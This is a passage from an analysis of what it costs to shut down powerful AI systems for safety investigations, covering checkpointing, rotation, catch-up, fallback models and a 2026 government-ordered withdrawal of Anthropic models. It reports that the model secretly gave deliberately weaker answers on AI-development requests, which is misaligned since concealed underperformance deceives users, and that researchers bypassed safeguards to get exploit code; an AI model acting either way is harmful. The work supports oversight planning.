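A developer can reduce *h* by saving more often. Each save takes a little time, so the best interval between saves balances that time against the work a failure would destroy. Lablup calculates this interval with a standard formula, √(2δ*M*), where δ is the time a save takes and *M* is the average time between failures. With 18-second saves and a failure every 56 hours, the best interval is 45 minutes, a third of what the cluster used for most of the run. One unannounced shutdown a week would reduce the average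 time between stops to about 40 hours and the best interval to 38 minutes, so the developer would need to save only slightly more often.

The waste looks larger when measured in GPU-hours instead of hours of training. According to *Checkmate* (2025), a failure during the training of Meta's Llama 3 405B model meant repeating 4,096 GPU-hours of work on average. But Meta was using about 16,000 GPUs and saving every half hour, so the average failure set training back by only about a quarter of an hour. In a test on 64 machines, a newer method, *PHOENIX* (2026), recovered from a failure in about 30 seconds, while an ordinary restart took 150 seconds plus the time to repeat lost work. However, *PHOENIX* swaps out failed machines while the rest of the job stays loaded, so it would not help a developer that had stopped everything.

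### Agents in the middle of a long task

An AI agent may work on one task for many hours, and if it has saved nothing, stopping it destroys all of that work. *NORA* (2026), which describes an agent for research with geographic data, gives the example of a five-round process that crashes in the third round and has to start again from the first.

Suppose a developer's agents save nothing and their tasks take about 12 hours. A stop will interrupt the average agent halfway through a task, so *h* is 6. Stopping the agents for one day in every seven would reduce output by 17.9%. Four-hour stops with the same total downtime would reduce it by 35.7%. If the developer stopped the agents for one hour in every seven, they would never have more than six hours to work, so they would finish nothing.

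Saving an agent's progress is easy in some settings. *SPROUT* (2026), a method for training agents that write software, saves the agent's files and conversation after every step and can restore both on a fresh machine. Agents may not leave programs running in the background, so everything that matters is on disk at the end of each step. Agents like these lose at most one step of work in a shutdown.

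Agents that use a web browser or outside services are harder to restore. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes a system that can save running programs, including a browser's memory, but closes their network connections when it restores them. The system's checks also cannot guarantee identical behaviour afterwards if outside services are involved. An agent restored halfway through a booking might find that the website had logged it out or sold the seat.

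The latest save may be the wrong place to resume, even if it is a perfect copy. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves a later edit that fails a required check. Starting over would repeat approved work, but restoring the latest save would bring back the failed edit. It is better to resume from the approved version, if the approval still applies. This problem would be more serious if staff had stopped the system because they were suspicious of it, since the latest save might contain whatever caused the alarm. They would want to go back to a point before the trouble began, and the further back they went, the larger *h* would be.

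Saved work can also go out of date during the stop. *NORA* suggests treating checkpoints more than 24 hours old as stale. Under that rule, an agent stopped for slightly more than a day would have to start again, even if it had saved its work carefully. So *h* does not always stay constant as stops get longer, although for most tasks the extra waste should still be small compared with the stop itself.

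### Few long stops or many short ones

Businesses report a similar pattern with power cuts. *ICE Calculator 2.0* (Larsen, 2025) estimates their cost from surveys of electricity customers in the United States. The average cost to a business is $609 for a cut of up to five minutes, $2,839 for two hours, $6,172 for eight hours and $12,646 for 24 hours. Twelve two-hour cuts would therefore cost about $34,000, or 2.7 times as much as a single 24-hour cut.

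That ratio probably exaggerates the difference for an AI developer. A 24-hour cut includes a night, when many businesses are closed and lose little, whereas AI agents can work through the night. The respondents were also estimating the cost of hypothetical cuts. But the costs they counted include labour to restart production and reprocessing materials, which correspond to *h*.

A developer cannot choose the length of every stop, since some must last until an investigation is finished, but it can avoid needless restarts. Each restart wastes *h* hours before the system produces anything new, so if staff expect to stop it again within that time, they should leave it off. If a drill is meant to test fallbacks and not the stopping procedure, they can hold it at the end of an investigation, while the system is already down. Where *h* is only a few minutes, these measures save little time, and the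 developer can use short stops freely.

### Planned days, random days and rotation

Advance warning reduces the loss from a stop mainly by reducing *h*. If staff know that the system will go down at midnight, they can save its work at 11:55 and avoid starting 12-hour tasks in the afternoon. On the figures from Lablup's cluster, this lowers the loss from a weekly day off from 15.2% to 14.6%, and the loss from the same downtime split into four-hour stops from 19.6% to 16.4%. Larsen found that advance warning was a significant factor in what a power cut costs a business. In a newer version of the model, *ICE Calculator 2* (Larsen, Carney and Eto, 2026) also examines costs by the time of day a cut begins.

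A developer could choose the day at random and still announce it the evening before, which leaves time to save work but not to rearrange the week. Random days make the gaps uneven. If one day is drawn separately for each week, two days off can be adjacent or as many as 12 working days apart. A developer can't announce an investigation the evening before, so it should estimate the cost of investigations from the less favourable values of *h*.

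A developer could also rotate the shutdowns by dividing the copies of its system into seven equal groups and turning off a different group each day. If the copies work independently, weekly output is the same as when they all stop on one day, but daily output stays at six-sevenths of its full level instead of falling to zero once a week. People who depend on the system would always have some of it available.

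Rotation works badly when the copies depend on each other. In a large training run, the machines exchange results at every step, so one slow machine holds up all the others. Turning off a seventh of them would stop the whole job unless engineers had first rearranged it to run on fewer. Rotation is also a poor response when staff suspect the model itself, since six-sevenths of the copies would still be running while they investigated.

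Rotation also doesn't test a full shutdown. Users can shift their requests to the groups that are still on, so the developer never finds out what breaks when all of them are off. The developer also never restarts everything at once, which is harder than restarting a part. When a job starts at ByteDance, all the machines fetch software packages of 25 to 40 gigabytes, and each has to wait for the slowest. The teams running Lablup's cluster hit a storage bottleneck with about 60 machines that had not appeared in tests with two to four. A developer that relied on rotation would still need to shut everything down occasionally.

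### Idle chips

Shutting down an AI system saves electricity, but the developer has already bought or rented the chips. If all the developer's costs were fixed, shutting down one day in seven would raise the cost of each unit of computing by one-sixth. If electricity makes up part of the cost, the rise is smaller, and a developer that shuts down only when electricity is expensive could in principle save money.

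Arzt and Wolf (2025), in *Navigating the Energy Doldrums*, worked out when that happens, using the Lichtenberg computing cluster at the Technical University of Darmstadt. Let ψ be the ratio of fixed costs to electricity costs when the cluster always runs, and let *k* be the price of electricity during the stops relative to its average price. Compared with running throughout, the cost of each unit of computing is then

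(ψ + 1 − *k* × *d*) / ((ψ + 1) × (1 − *d*)).

This is below 1, meaning that shutdowns save money, only if *k* is greater than ψ + 1. Lichtenberg's fixed costs are about twice its electricity costs, so electricity during the stops would have to cost more than three times its average price.

German wholesale prices were that high for a few hours at a time in 2024. According to the model, turning the cluster off for about 0.8% of the year, or 72 hours, would have been best and would have cut the cost of computing by 0.54%. Shutting it down for more than 3.3% of the year would have cost more than it saved. Week-long shutdowns would never have saved money, because no week's average price was high enough. In South Australia, where prices vary far more, a cluster with the same ratio of costs could have been off for up to 25.7% of the time without raising the cost per unit of computing.

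These results are upper limits because the model assumes that the cluster can stop and restart instantly and at no cost. Arzt and Wolf doubt that Lichtenberg would have gained anything after the cost of real restarts. The cluster also buys its electricity at a fixed price, so it would have needed a different contract to save anything.

The timing of safety alarms doesn't depend on the price of electricity. On randomly chosen days, *k* averages 1, and with Lichtenberg's costs, shutting down one day a week would reduce total spending by 4.8% and output by 14.3%, so each unit of computing would cost 11.1% more. These figures apply if the chips stand idle, but a developer that has stopped one AI system can often use its chips for something else.

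## Moving work to other times and other tasks

A shutdown stops the AI system, but the people and chips that work alongside it are still available. The developer can put them to other useful work during the shutdown, then catch up on the system's postponed work after the restart. Greenblatt mentions substitution in one line of a footnote to *One “9” of uptime reliability for dangerously powerful AIs might suffice*, but does not say how it would happen or how much it would save.

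### Catching up afterwards

A developer can catch up only if the system has spare capacity after the restart. Suppose the developer normally uses a share *u* of what the system could do at full speed. A one-day stop leaves *u* days of full-speed work undone, and each later day has room for 1 − *u* of it, so catching up takes

*u* / (1 − *u*) days.

A system that is normally busy 80% of the time needs four days to catch up after a one-day shutdown. If the developer shuts it down for one day every week, it has six days to catch up, which is enough as long as *u*, the share of time it is normally busy, is no more than six-sevenths. More generally, if the system is shut down for a share *d* of the time, postponing work avoids the whole loss as long as *u* is no higher than 1 − *d*. Above that, the developer loses a share 1 − (1 − *d*) / *u* of the system's output.

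| Share of capacity normally used | Days to catch up after a one-day stop | Output lost with one day off in seven |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0% |
| 80% | 4 | 0% |
| 85.7% | 6 | 0% |
| 90% | 9 | 4.8% |
| 95% | 19 | 9.8% |
| 100% | never | 14.3% |

Leading laboratories are short of chips and probably keep nearly all of them busy, which would put them near the bottom of the table. But they use the chips for several kinds of work and can change when they do each kind. Suppose a laboratory uses 30% of its chips for AI agents that do research and 70% for experiments. Over a week, the agents use the equivalent of 2.1 days of the whole cluster, and experiments use 4.9. If the laboratory shuts the agents down for a day, it can give every chip to experiments that day, then give the agents 35% of the chips and experiments 65% on the other six days. The agents still get 2.1 days over the week, and experiments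 still get 4.9, made up of 3.9 from the six days and 1 from the shutdown day.

This swap requires the laboratory to have a full day of experiments ready to run before the stop begins. The agents' work must also be divisible among more copies, because the laboratory makes up the time by running a sixth more of them. A long task in which each step depends on the last would not go any faster with more copies.

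The swap also gets harder as agents use more of the chips. Once they use more than six-sevenths, the laboratory can't fit their week's work into six days even if it runs no experiments. It isn't known how close laboratories are to that point. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, found no data on how much laboratories spend on running AI models for their own research. They cite OpenAI's statement in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share could have been tiny, so this is better evidence that the share is growing than of how large it is.

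The swap would not work during some investigations. If staff suspect a model of sabotage, they may not want to run the experiments it designed, and the laboratory would then have to give its chips work unrelated to that model. After the July break-in, OpenAI paused some of the research runs themselves.

### Other work during the stop

Many experiments can run without a researcher once someone has set them up. A laboratory can repeat a training run with different random starting values, try a method on models of several sizes, or run a long set of tests on an older model. It would use its chips less efficiently than usual, though. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on how far a shortage of chips would hold back AI that improves AI, lists ways a laboratory could use abundant researchers, including designing better experiments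 and stopping unpromising ones early. With the agents off, a failed run might occupy its chips until a person noticed.

For people, the value of the other work depends on whether they would have had to do it anyway. A researcher who spends one working day in five reading, planning and writing up results without AI can move that work to the shutdown day and lose nothing over the week. If she has already finished it and tidies old files instead, she loses most of the day. If an hour of the other work is worth *q* times as much as an hour of her usual work with the system, her loss is *d* × (1 − *q*), or 4.3% for one day in seven with *q* = 0.7.

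The value of *q* falls as a stop gets longer, because people do the most useful waiting tasks first. It also depends on how much notice staff get. If they learn of a shutdown the evening before, they can save their reading for it, but if an alarm stops the system without warning, they may have already done that week's reading.

### A queue for review

Review is the most promising task to move, since AI systems can already produce work faster than people can check it. Suppose an AI system writes ten changes to a laboratory's software each day, and people can review six. If the laboratory shuts the system down one day in seven, the system writes 60 changes a week instead of 70. The reviewers still get through 42 a week, because they work on the backlog on the shutdown day. The backlog grows by 18 changes a week instead of 28, and reviewed output doesn't fall.

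The system could be down for two days in every five before reviewers ran out of changes to review. If it writes *a* changes a day and people can review *b*, with *b* smaller than *a*, shutdowns reduce the number of reviewed changes only when *d*, the fraction of days the system is down, exceeds 1 − *b* / *a*. The next table holds *a* at ten and varies *b*.

| Reviews possible per day | Reviewed per day without shutdowns | Reviewed per day with one day off in seven | Loss |
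|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 0% |
| 9 | 9 | 8.6 | 4.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 8.6 | 14.3% |
| 12 | 10 | 8.6 | 14.3% |

If people can review nine changes a day, the queue grows by only one on each day the system runs, so six changes are waiting on the shutdown day and the reviewers finish early. If they can review ten or more, writing is the bottleneck, so no backlog builds up and output again falls in full proportion to the time the system is off.

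A laboratory would not let a queue grow by 28 changes a week forever. It might tell the system to write only six a day. The system would then be busy 60% of the time, and could make up for the shutdown by writing seven a day on the other six days. Either way, the laboratory has more writing capacity than it needs, and the shutdown uses up some of the excess.

The zero in the first row reflects the number of changes, not their quality. Reviewers with ten changes to choose from can skip the worst four, but they have less choice when the supply is smaller. Suppose the changes' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and reviewers can immediately tell which are best. The best six of ten are worth 0.70 on average, while the best six of 8.6 are worth 0.65. The laboratory then loses 7.1% of the value of its reviewed work, half the proportional loss. If reviewers take changes in the order they arrive,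 there is no such loss.

The example also assumes that people can review without the AI system. If they can't, they review 36 changes a week instead of 42, and the loss is 14.3% no matter how long the queue is.

### Evidence from software development

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one from the same calendar week a year earlier, because many people who seemed not to use AI when the adopter started may have been using it privately. Adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and releases of finished software by only 30%.

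They attribute this drop to human work at the later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the output of one stage and the human effort at the next is 0.25. This elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below one and substitutes when it is above one.

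When σ is 0.25, losing some of a plentiful input reduces output very little. Suppose that in one stage of their model, commits and human effort carried equal weight before AI. Raising commits by 180% then increases the stage's output by 24%. If a weekly shutdown removes a seventh of those commits, output is still 23% above its old level, because people had little time to deal with most of the missing commits. This figure is a weekly average, and it depends on a backlog, because a stage that receives no commits on a given day and has none waiting produces nothing that day.

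*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to double the number of pull requests, or proposed changes, that they completed per person. They reached that target in April 2026. By then, the total number of pull requests was 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level. If each reviewer had kept to the old workload, developers could have gone without AI-written changes about half the time before the reviewers ran out of work.

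The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Requests that still got a careful human review waited longer. The slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from first commit to completion in 2026, compared with about 63 before the increase. A queue of code waiting for human review makes a shutdown less disruptive, but the company removed much of that queue by having AI do the reviewing. A shutdown in 2026 would have stopped the writing and most of the reviewing together, unless the company used different models for the two jobs.

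Both studies measured what happened as people gained AI tools over weeks or months, and losing a tool for a day is not simply the reverse. He et al. found a gain of about 12% when a developer first used AI, and a doubling only after roughly nine months of use. People who have reorganised their work that thoroughly may not be able to return to their old methods overnight. But they would have a backlog to work on, which new users did not have. The developers in both studies also mostly chose when to start using AI, so part of the measured gain may reflect who adopted it. The studies do show that checking and finishing work can lag far behind writing it. Better evidence about sudden losses comes from people whose access to AI was cut off.

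### Whether experiments can replace researchers

In AI research, the slow stage may be experiments, which need chips. When a developer stops its AI researchers, experiments can continue, so the cost depends partly on how well computing and research labour can replace each other. Economists often describe this with the formula

*F* = (½ × *K*^ρ + ½ × *L*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1) / σ,

where *F* is research output, *K* is computing for experiments and *L* is research labour. The halves give the two inputs equal weight, which is an assumption. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. The table shows how much output falls if AI systems do all the research labour, a weekly shutdown removes a seventh of it, and experiments get as much computing as before.

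| σ | Loss if labour and computing are equal (*L* = *K*) | Loss if labour is ten times as plentiful (*L* = 10*K*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8.2% | less than 0.1% |
| 0.83 | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| 1 | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| 2.58 | 7.2% | 11.6% |

σ hardly matters when labour and computing are equal, but it matters a great deal once AI has made research labour abundant. If labour and computing are strong complements, the laboratory already has more ideas than it can test, so it loses almost no output when AI researchers are idle. If they are good substitutes, each additional researcher still adds to output, and the loss is not far below the proportional 14.3%.

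These figures assume that the laboratory can store ideas and test them later. If no ideas are waiting to be tested on the shutdown day, *L* is zero. Experiments alone would then produce about a third of a normal day's output with σ at 2.58 and otherwise equal inputs, and none with σ at 1 or below. A laboratory where labour and computing are complements therefore has the most to gain from keeping a queue of experiments.

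Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from spending by OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, looking at how research computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Their first model gives a σ of 2.58, which makes computing and labour good substitutes. Their second model uses the number of experiments a laboratory could afford to run at nearly the size of the largest models. It gives a σ of −0.10, which is an impossible value but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would make computing and labour almost perfect complements.

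The models give different results because training runs grew so much. Each unit of computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories bought far more of it per employee, as they would if computing could replace labour. But a near-frontier experiment needed so many more units that its price rose faster than wages.

The data are too limited to show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the staff numbers do not separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu also assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Another estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, is that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing that year on experiments and 10% on final training runs. The two figures may be based on different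 definitions of training. A constant error in the ratio would not change σ, because the method relies on proportional changes, but if the ratio changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu also co-wrote the Cunningham paper, which calls their findings inconclusive.

Forethought argues that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to σ between 0.83 and 1, partly because stronger complementarity would put an implausibly low ceiling on the speed of AI progress even with unlimited researchers. If that range is right, a laboratory with ten times as much labour as in the balanced case would lose roughly 6 to 7% from a weekly shutdown, about half the proportional loss. By contrast, Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test,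 which suggests that chips limit progress more than researchers do.

In a note published by METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, Cunningham and Whitfill themselves write that the evidence for such a bottleneck is not overwhelming. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an economic model of AI research from October 2026, still treats strong complementarity between experiments and research labour as only a possibility.

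Forethought notes that estimates over short periods usually find inputs harder to substitute than estimates over long ones, because people need time to find methods that suit what they have. A laboratory that loses its AI researchers without warning has no time to adapt and is left with half-designed experiments. If it loses them every week, it can reorganise, for example by having them prepare a day's worth of experiments in advance.

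Regular shutdowns could also help answer the question. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, argue that the debate rests on weaker data than most people realise. Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal study would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing. Because that would be expensive, they suggest asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. A laboratory that stopped its agents on random days while experiments continued would be running part of the ideal study. It would have to track results for weeks afterwards, since the effect of losing a day of ideas might not appear until the queue of experiments ran low.

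### Factories with electricity for part of the week

Industry has longer experience of losing an important input for part of the week. During a dispute with coal miners, the British government limited most businesses to electricity on three consecutive days a week from 1 January to 7 March 1974. It also banned longer working hours on those days, and exempted essential services such as hospitals. A business that normally worked five days a week had electricity on 40% fewer working days, but industrial output fell by much less than 40%. Some offices worked by candlelight, some factories ran their own generators, and many got more done while they had power. A factory that worked only on its three days with electricity would have had to produce a third more on each of them to keep its loss to 20%.

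The three-day week is suggestive evidence at best. It covered the whole country, so there were no similar British firms with full power to compare against, and the rise in oil prices was hurting the economy at the same time. Firms could also sell from stock and put off maintenance for ten weeks, but they could not have kept this up for years.

To estimate the effect of power shortages on Indian manufacturers, Allcott, Collard-Wexler and O'Connell (2016) used changes in the supply of hydroelectric power, which depends on water and not on how well local factories are doing. Comparing places with many and few power cuts would have been misleading, because shortages can be worst where industry is growing fastest. Shortages reduced the average plant's revenue by 5 to 10%, but its productivity fell much less. A plant that stops for lack of power can save most of its materials for later, so it produces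 less without wasting much of what it has bought.

Generators are cheaper per unit of power for large plants, so small plants more often had none and were harmed more. The economists' simulations also suggest that electricity companies could substantially reduce the damage by offering contracts under which some customers agree to interruptions. Similarly, an AI developer that needs to stop only part of its work could first stop the teams that have said they can most easily wait.

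An AI shutdown should reduce output less than a power cut of the same length, because laboratories can store an AI system's ideas, code and experiment designs, whereas factories can't easily store electricity. However, catching up afterwards may be harder. Most factories in 1974 were idle at night and at weekends, and could have caught up then if the rules had allowed it. AI agents may already work around the clock, in which case their developer could catch up only by using spare chips or taking chips from other work.

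British firms also stopped together, so none of them lost ground to a domestic competitor with a full week's power. A laboratory that shuts down alone may maintain most of its output and still fall behind its competitors. A factory with a generator gets the same electricity at a higher price, but a laboratory that has shut down its best AI system must use weaker models or people instead.

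## Handing the work to weaker models or to people

Some of an AI system's work can't wait for the restart. A developer can give that work to people, who did it before the system existed, or to a weaker model. The cost of the shutdown then depends on how fast the substitute works compared with the system.

### The loss with a fallback

Let *s* be a team's speed with the strong system and *v* its speed during a shutdown, both as multiples of its speed without AI. If the team works twice as fast with the system as without AI, *s* is 2. During a shutdown, *v* is 1 if the team has no AI, and between 1 and *s* if it uses a weaker model.

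With a downtime share of *d*, the team works at speed *s* for a share 1 − *d* of the year and at speed *v* for the rest. Its output is *s* × (1 − *d*) + *v* × *d*, whereas a year without shutdowns would have given *s*. The difference is *d* × (*s* − *v*), and dividing by *s* gives the share of output lost:

*d* × (1 − *v* / *s*).

If nobody takes over the work, *v* is zero and the team loses the full share *d*. The table gives the loss for one day off in seven.

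| Speed with the strong system (*s*) | Fallback | Speed during the shutdown (*v*) | Output lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | People only | 1 | 7.1% |
| 2 | People with a weaker model | 1.6 | 2.9% |
| 10 | People only | 1 | 12.9% |
| 10 | People with a weaker model | 5 | 7.1% |

Two rows have the same loss because only the ratio of *v* to *s* matters. A fallback saves less the further ahead the strong system is. People working alone halve the loss when *s* is 2, but when *s* is 50 they reduce it only from 14.3% to 14.0%. Greenblatt's proposal is about very powerful systems, so human labour may save little in the cases he cares about most.

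Weaker models can prevent more of the lost work because they improve too. Suppose the speed-up from a developer's newest model doubles every six months, and the fallback is one of its older models. A model three months behind works at 71% of the newest one's speed, so a weekly shutdown reduces the work done by 4.2%. With a model a year behind, the reduction is 10.7%. Neither figure grows over time, as long as the pace of improvement and the gap between the models stay the same.

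The developer can't always use its second-best model, though, because that model may be nearly as dangerous as the best. In the formula, *v* has to be the speed with the strongest model that the developer is willing to leave running, counting only useful work. If a weaker model works at 80% of the strong system's speed, but people have to throw away an extra fifth of its output, the ratio falls to 0.64 and the loss rises from 2.9% to 5.1%.

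A good fallback also lets a developer investigate more alarms. When *v* / *s* is 0.8, the developer loses the equivalent of 12 minutes of work for each hour of shutdown. At 90% uptime, the 876 hours of downtime allowed a year would therefore result in about as much lost work as 175 hours of downtime without a fallback.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, Anthropic's customers suddenly lost access to its two most capable models, which it had released on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was for general use, and Claude Mythos 5 was for a small group of cyberdefence organisations in the programme Project Glasswing. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards.

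At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using two of its models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to AI Central's *Grounded*, by 9:59 that evening, software that requested either model received an error message pointing to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model. Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models stayed available.

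The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic disputed that this justified a withdrawal, but complied. On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations, more than 100 companies and federal agencies according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Most customers had gone without the models for 18 to 19 days, about 5% of a year.

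Before the withdrawal, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 as a fallback for certain requests. Fable 5 comes with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests for signs of misuse. If they flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests, and argued that an answer from Opus was much better for users than a refusal. This arrangement is a small version of Greenblatt's idea of stopping only some uses, and the fallback made it easier for Anthropic to accept false alarms.

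Fable 5 was still partly restricted after it returned to service. To bring it back, Anthropic trained a stricter classifier that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the restored model worse than the one they had briefly used in June.

### How far behind Opus 4.8 was

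The measured gap between the models varies widely with the task. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, *Behold Mythos!* puts Fable 5 only four points ahead of Opus 4.8, the next-best model at the time. On ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, The Decoder reports scores of 78% for Mythos 5 and 40% for Opus 4.8. Members of Project Glasswing may have had a better substitute in Mythos Preview, an earlier model they had been using, which scored 69%. Anthropic said the order did not affect its other models, which suggests that members could return to Mythos Preview.

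Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Fable 5's lead over its other models grows as tasks get longer and more complex. Its scientists preferred Mythos 5's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models in about 80% of blind comparisons. The payments company Stripe told Anthropic that Fable 5 had changed code throughout a 50-million-line codebase in one day, a job that would have taken a team more than two months by hand. This suggests an *s* of more than 40 for that job, so if people were the only fallback, a weekly shutdown would have caused almost the full 14.3% loss. But Stripe's example doesn't show how long Opus 4.8 would have taken, and Anthropic chose it to promote a new product.

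None of these results can be put straight into the formula, because test scores don't measure speed. A model that solves half as many problems as another may be just as fast on the problems it can solve, and useless on the rest. If someone treated the ExploitBench scores as speeds, *v* / *s* would be about 0.5 and the loss from a weekly shutdown would be 7%. If they did the same with the Intelligence Index, where the gap is small, they might expect hardly any loss.

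### What the withdrawal cost

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the work that customers lost, so the available evidence is about usage and revenue.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) counted the tokens (word fragments) that developers sent to models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software access to models from many companies. The table shows its weekly results, with Anthropic's tokens calculated from the totals and shares.

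| Week in June | Tokens sent to all models | Anthropic's share | Tokens sent to Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 | 24 trillion | 19.1% | 4.6 trillion |
| 9–15 | 29 trillion | 20.7% | 6.0 trillion |
| 16–22 | 32 trillion | 17.7% | 5.7 trillion |
| 23–29 | 32 trillion | 17.6% | 5.6 trillion |

Anthropic's share of OpenRouter usage fell by about three percentage points after the withdrawal, and the article concludes that competitors, mainly the Chinese company Z.ai, took its customers. But Anthropic's models received about a fifth more text in the last week of June than in the week before Fable 5 came out, so most of the drop may be due to growth elsewhere on OpenRouter rather than customers leaving.

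Another likely cause of Z.ai's gain is its new model, GLM-5.2, which it announced on 16 June, four days after the withdrawal. If developers had been replacing Fable 5 with Z.ai's models, usage of the older GLM-5.1 should have risen immediately. Instead, it fell from about 63 billion tokens a day to between 36 and 50 billion over the next three days, and jumped to 231 billion only on the day of the announcement. Two of those three days were a weekend, but usage was also below normal on Monday.

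Anthropic appears to have lost a modest amount of revenue. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, wrote that the company's revenue growth "took a hit in June", largely because of the government's restrictions, but later recovered. Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. These figures measure Anthropic's loss, not its customers'. A customer who switched to Opus 4.8 paid half as much per token, so Anthropic could lose revenue even if that customer got nearly as much done.

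The withdrawal is a weak test of what happens when people lose a system they rely on. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it had been available to them for only three days. Few could have built it into their work by then, and most had been using Opus 4.8 or something similar the week before. *Quantitative Analysis* reports that the research firm Forrester expected limited direct losses for the same reason.

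Many customers did not need the model much, even after it returned. Hammond cites data from the payments company Ramp on 70,000 businesses, which in late August spent only about 11% of their money for Anthropic's tools on Fable 5. If they paid half as much per token for everything else, Fable 5 handled about 6% of their Anthropic tokens. Analysts and investors told Hammond that the high price was one reason, and that older models could do most of what businesses wanted. For that work, *v* / *s* must be close to 1. The average could still hide large losses for a few customers with harder problems. *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban* (Stan, 2026) reported on 15 June that more than 100 cybersecurity experts were demanding the models back.

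As a rough estimate, someone who had moved all their work to Fable 5 and worked 80% as fast with Opus 4.8 would have lost about 1% of a year's output over the whole withdrawal. If they worked 50% as fast, they would have lost 2.5%. The 80% and 50% are guesses.

The case also provides little evidence about AI research, the use Greenblatt has in mind. AI Central reports that Fable 5 at first gave users deliberately weaker answers to requests about developing advanced language models, without telling them. Anthropic apologised within two days and promised to make all such restrictions visible, but it kept this one. Customers who build language models therefore never had the full system for that work. Anthropic's own researchers may have had it, and the order covered the foreign nationals among them, but the company's statements do not mention any effect on its research.

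### How readily people switch models

Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, used OpenRouter data from January to April 2025 to study what happened when companies released new models. After Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet clearly fell, while usage of comparable models from other companies showed no obvious change. When Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, no competing model lost much usage. Fradkin interprets this as a sign that Google's models expanded the market.

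If people reverse these choices when a model disappears, most users of a new Claude model would go back to the previous one. The June figures fit this, since most of Anthropic's traffic stayed with Anthropic. If the model had expanded the market, much of its work would probably stop, because nobody was doing it before. But counting that work as a total loss would exaggerate the harm if people took it on only because the model was cheap.

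Fradkin also found that popular applications used several models. The programming tools Cline and Roo Code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet most, with Gemini 2.5 Pro a strong second. SillyTavern and Shapes Inc, two applications for chatting with invented characters, had quite different mixes. An application that already works with several models can switch quickly when one goes down, and OpenRouter lets developers name fallback models in advance. However, the data are for whole applications, so each individual user may have used only one model.

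Fradkin acknowledges other limits of the study. OpenRouter handles a disproportionate amount of programming and role-play, and its data exclude people who use a company's own chatbot. Other events around a release could also have changed demand. The results are also harder to apply to shutdowns, because these users chose when to switch, while users of a model that is shut down have to switch at once.

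Newer evidence suggests that users now switch between companies more easily. OpenAI cut the prices of two models, Terra and Luna, from 27 July to 14 August 2026. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* found that daily usage rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, and that most of the share OpenAI gained came from other companies' models. These users switched for a discount, so they may be the ones who cared least which model they used.

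Nearly a third of the users who tried a discounted model kept using one. When a developer sells access to its system, customers who go to a competitor during each shutdown may lose little work, but some won't come back. An internal research system doesn't carry this risk, because the developer decides which model its staff use.

### When the fallback cannot take all the work

The formula assumes that the fallback takes over all the work as soon as the strong system stops. If it takes over only a share *c* and the rest goes undone, the loss becomes

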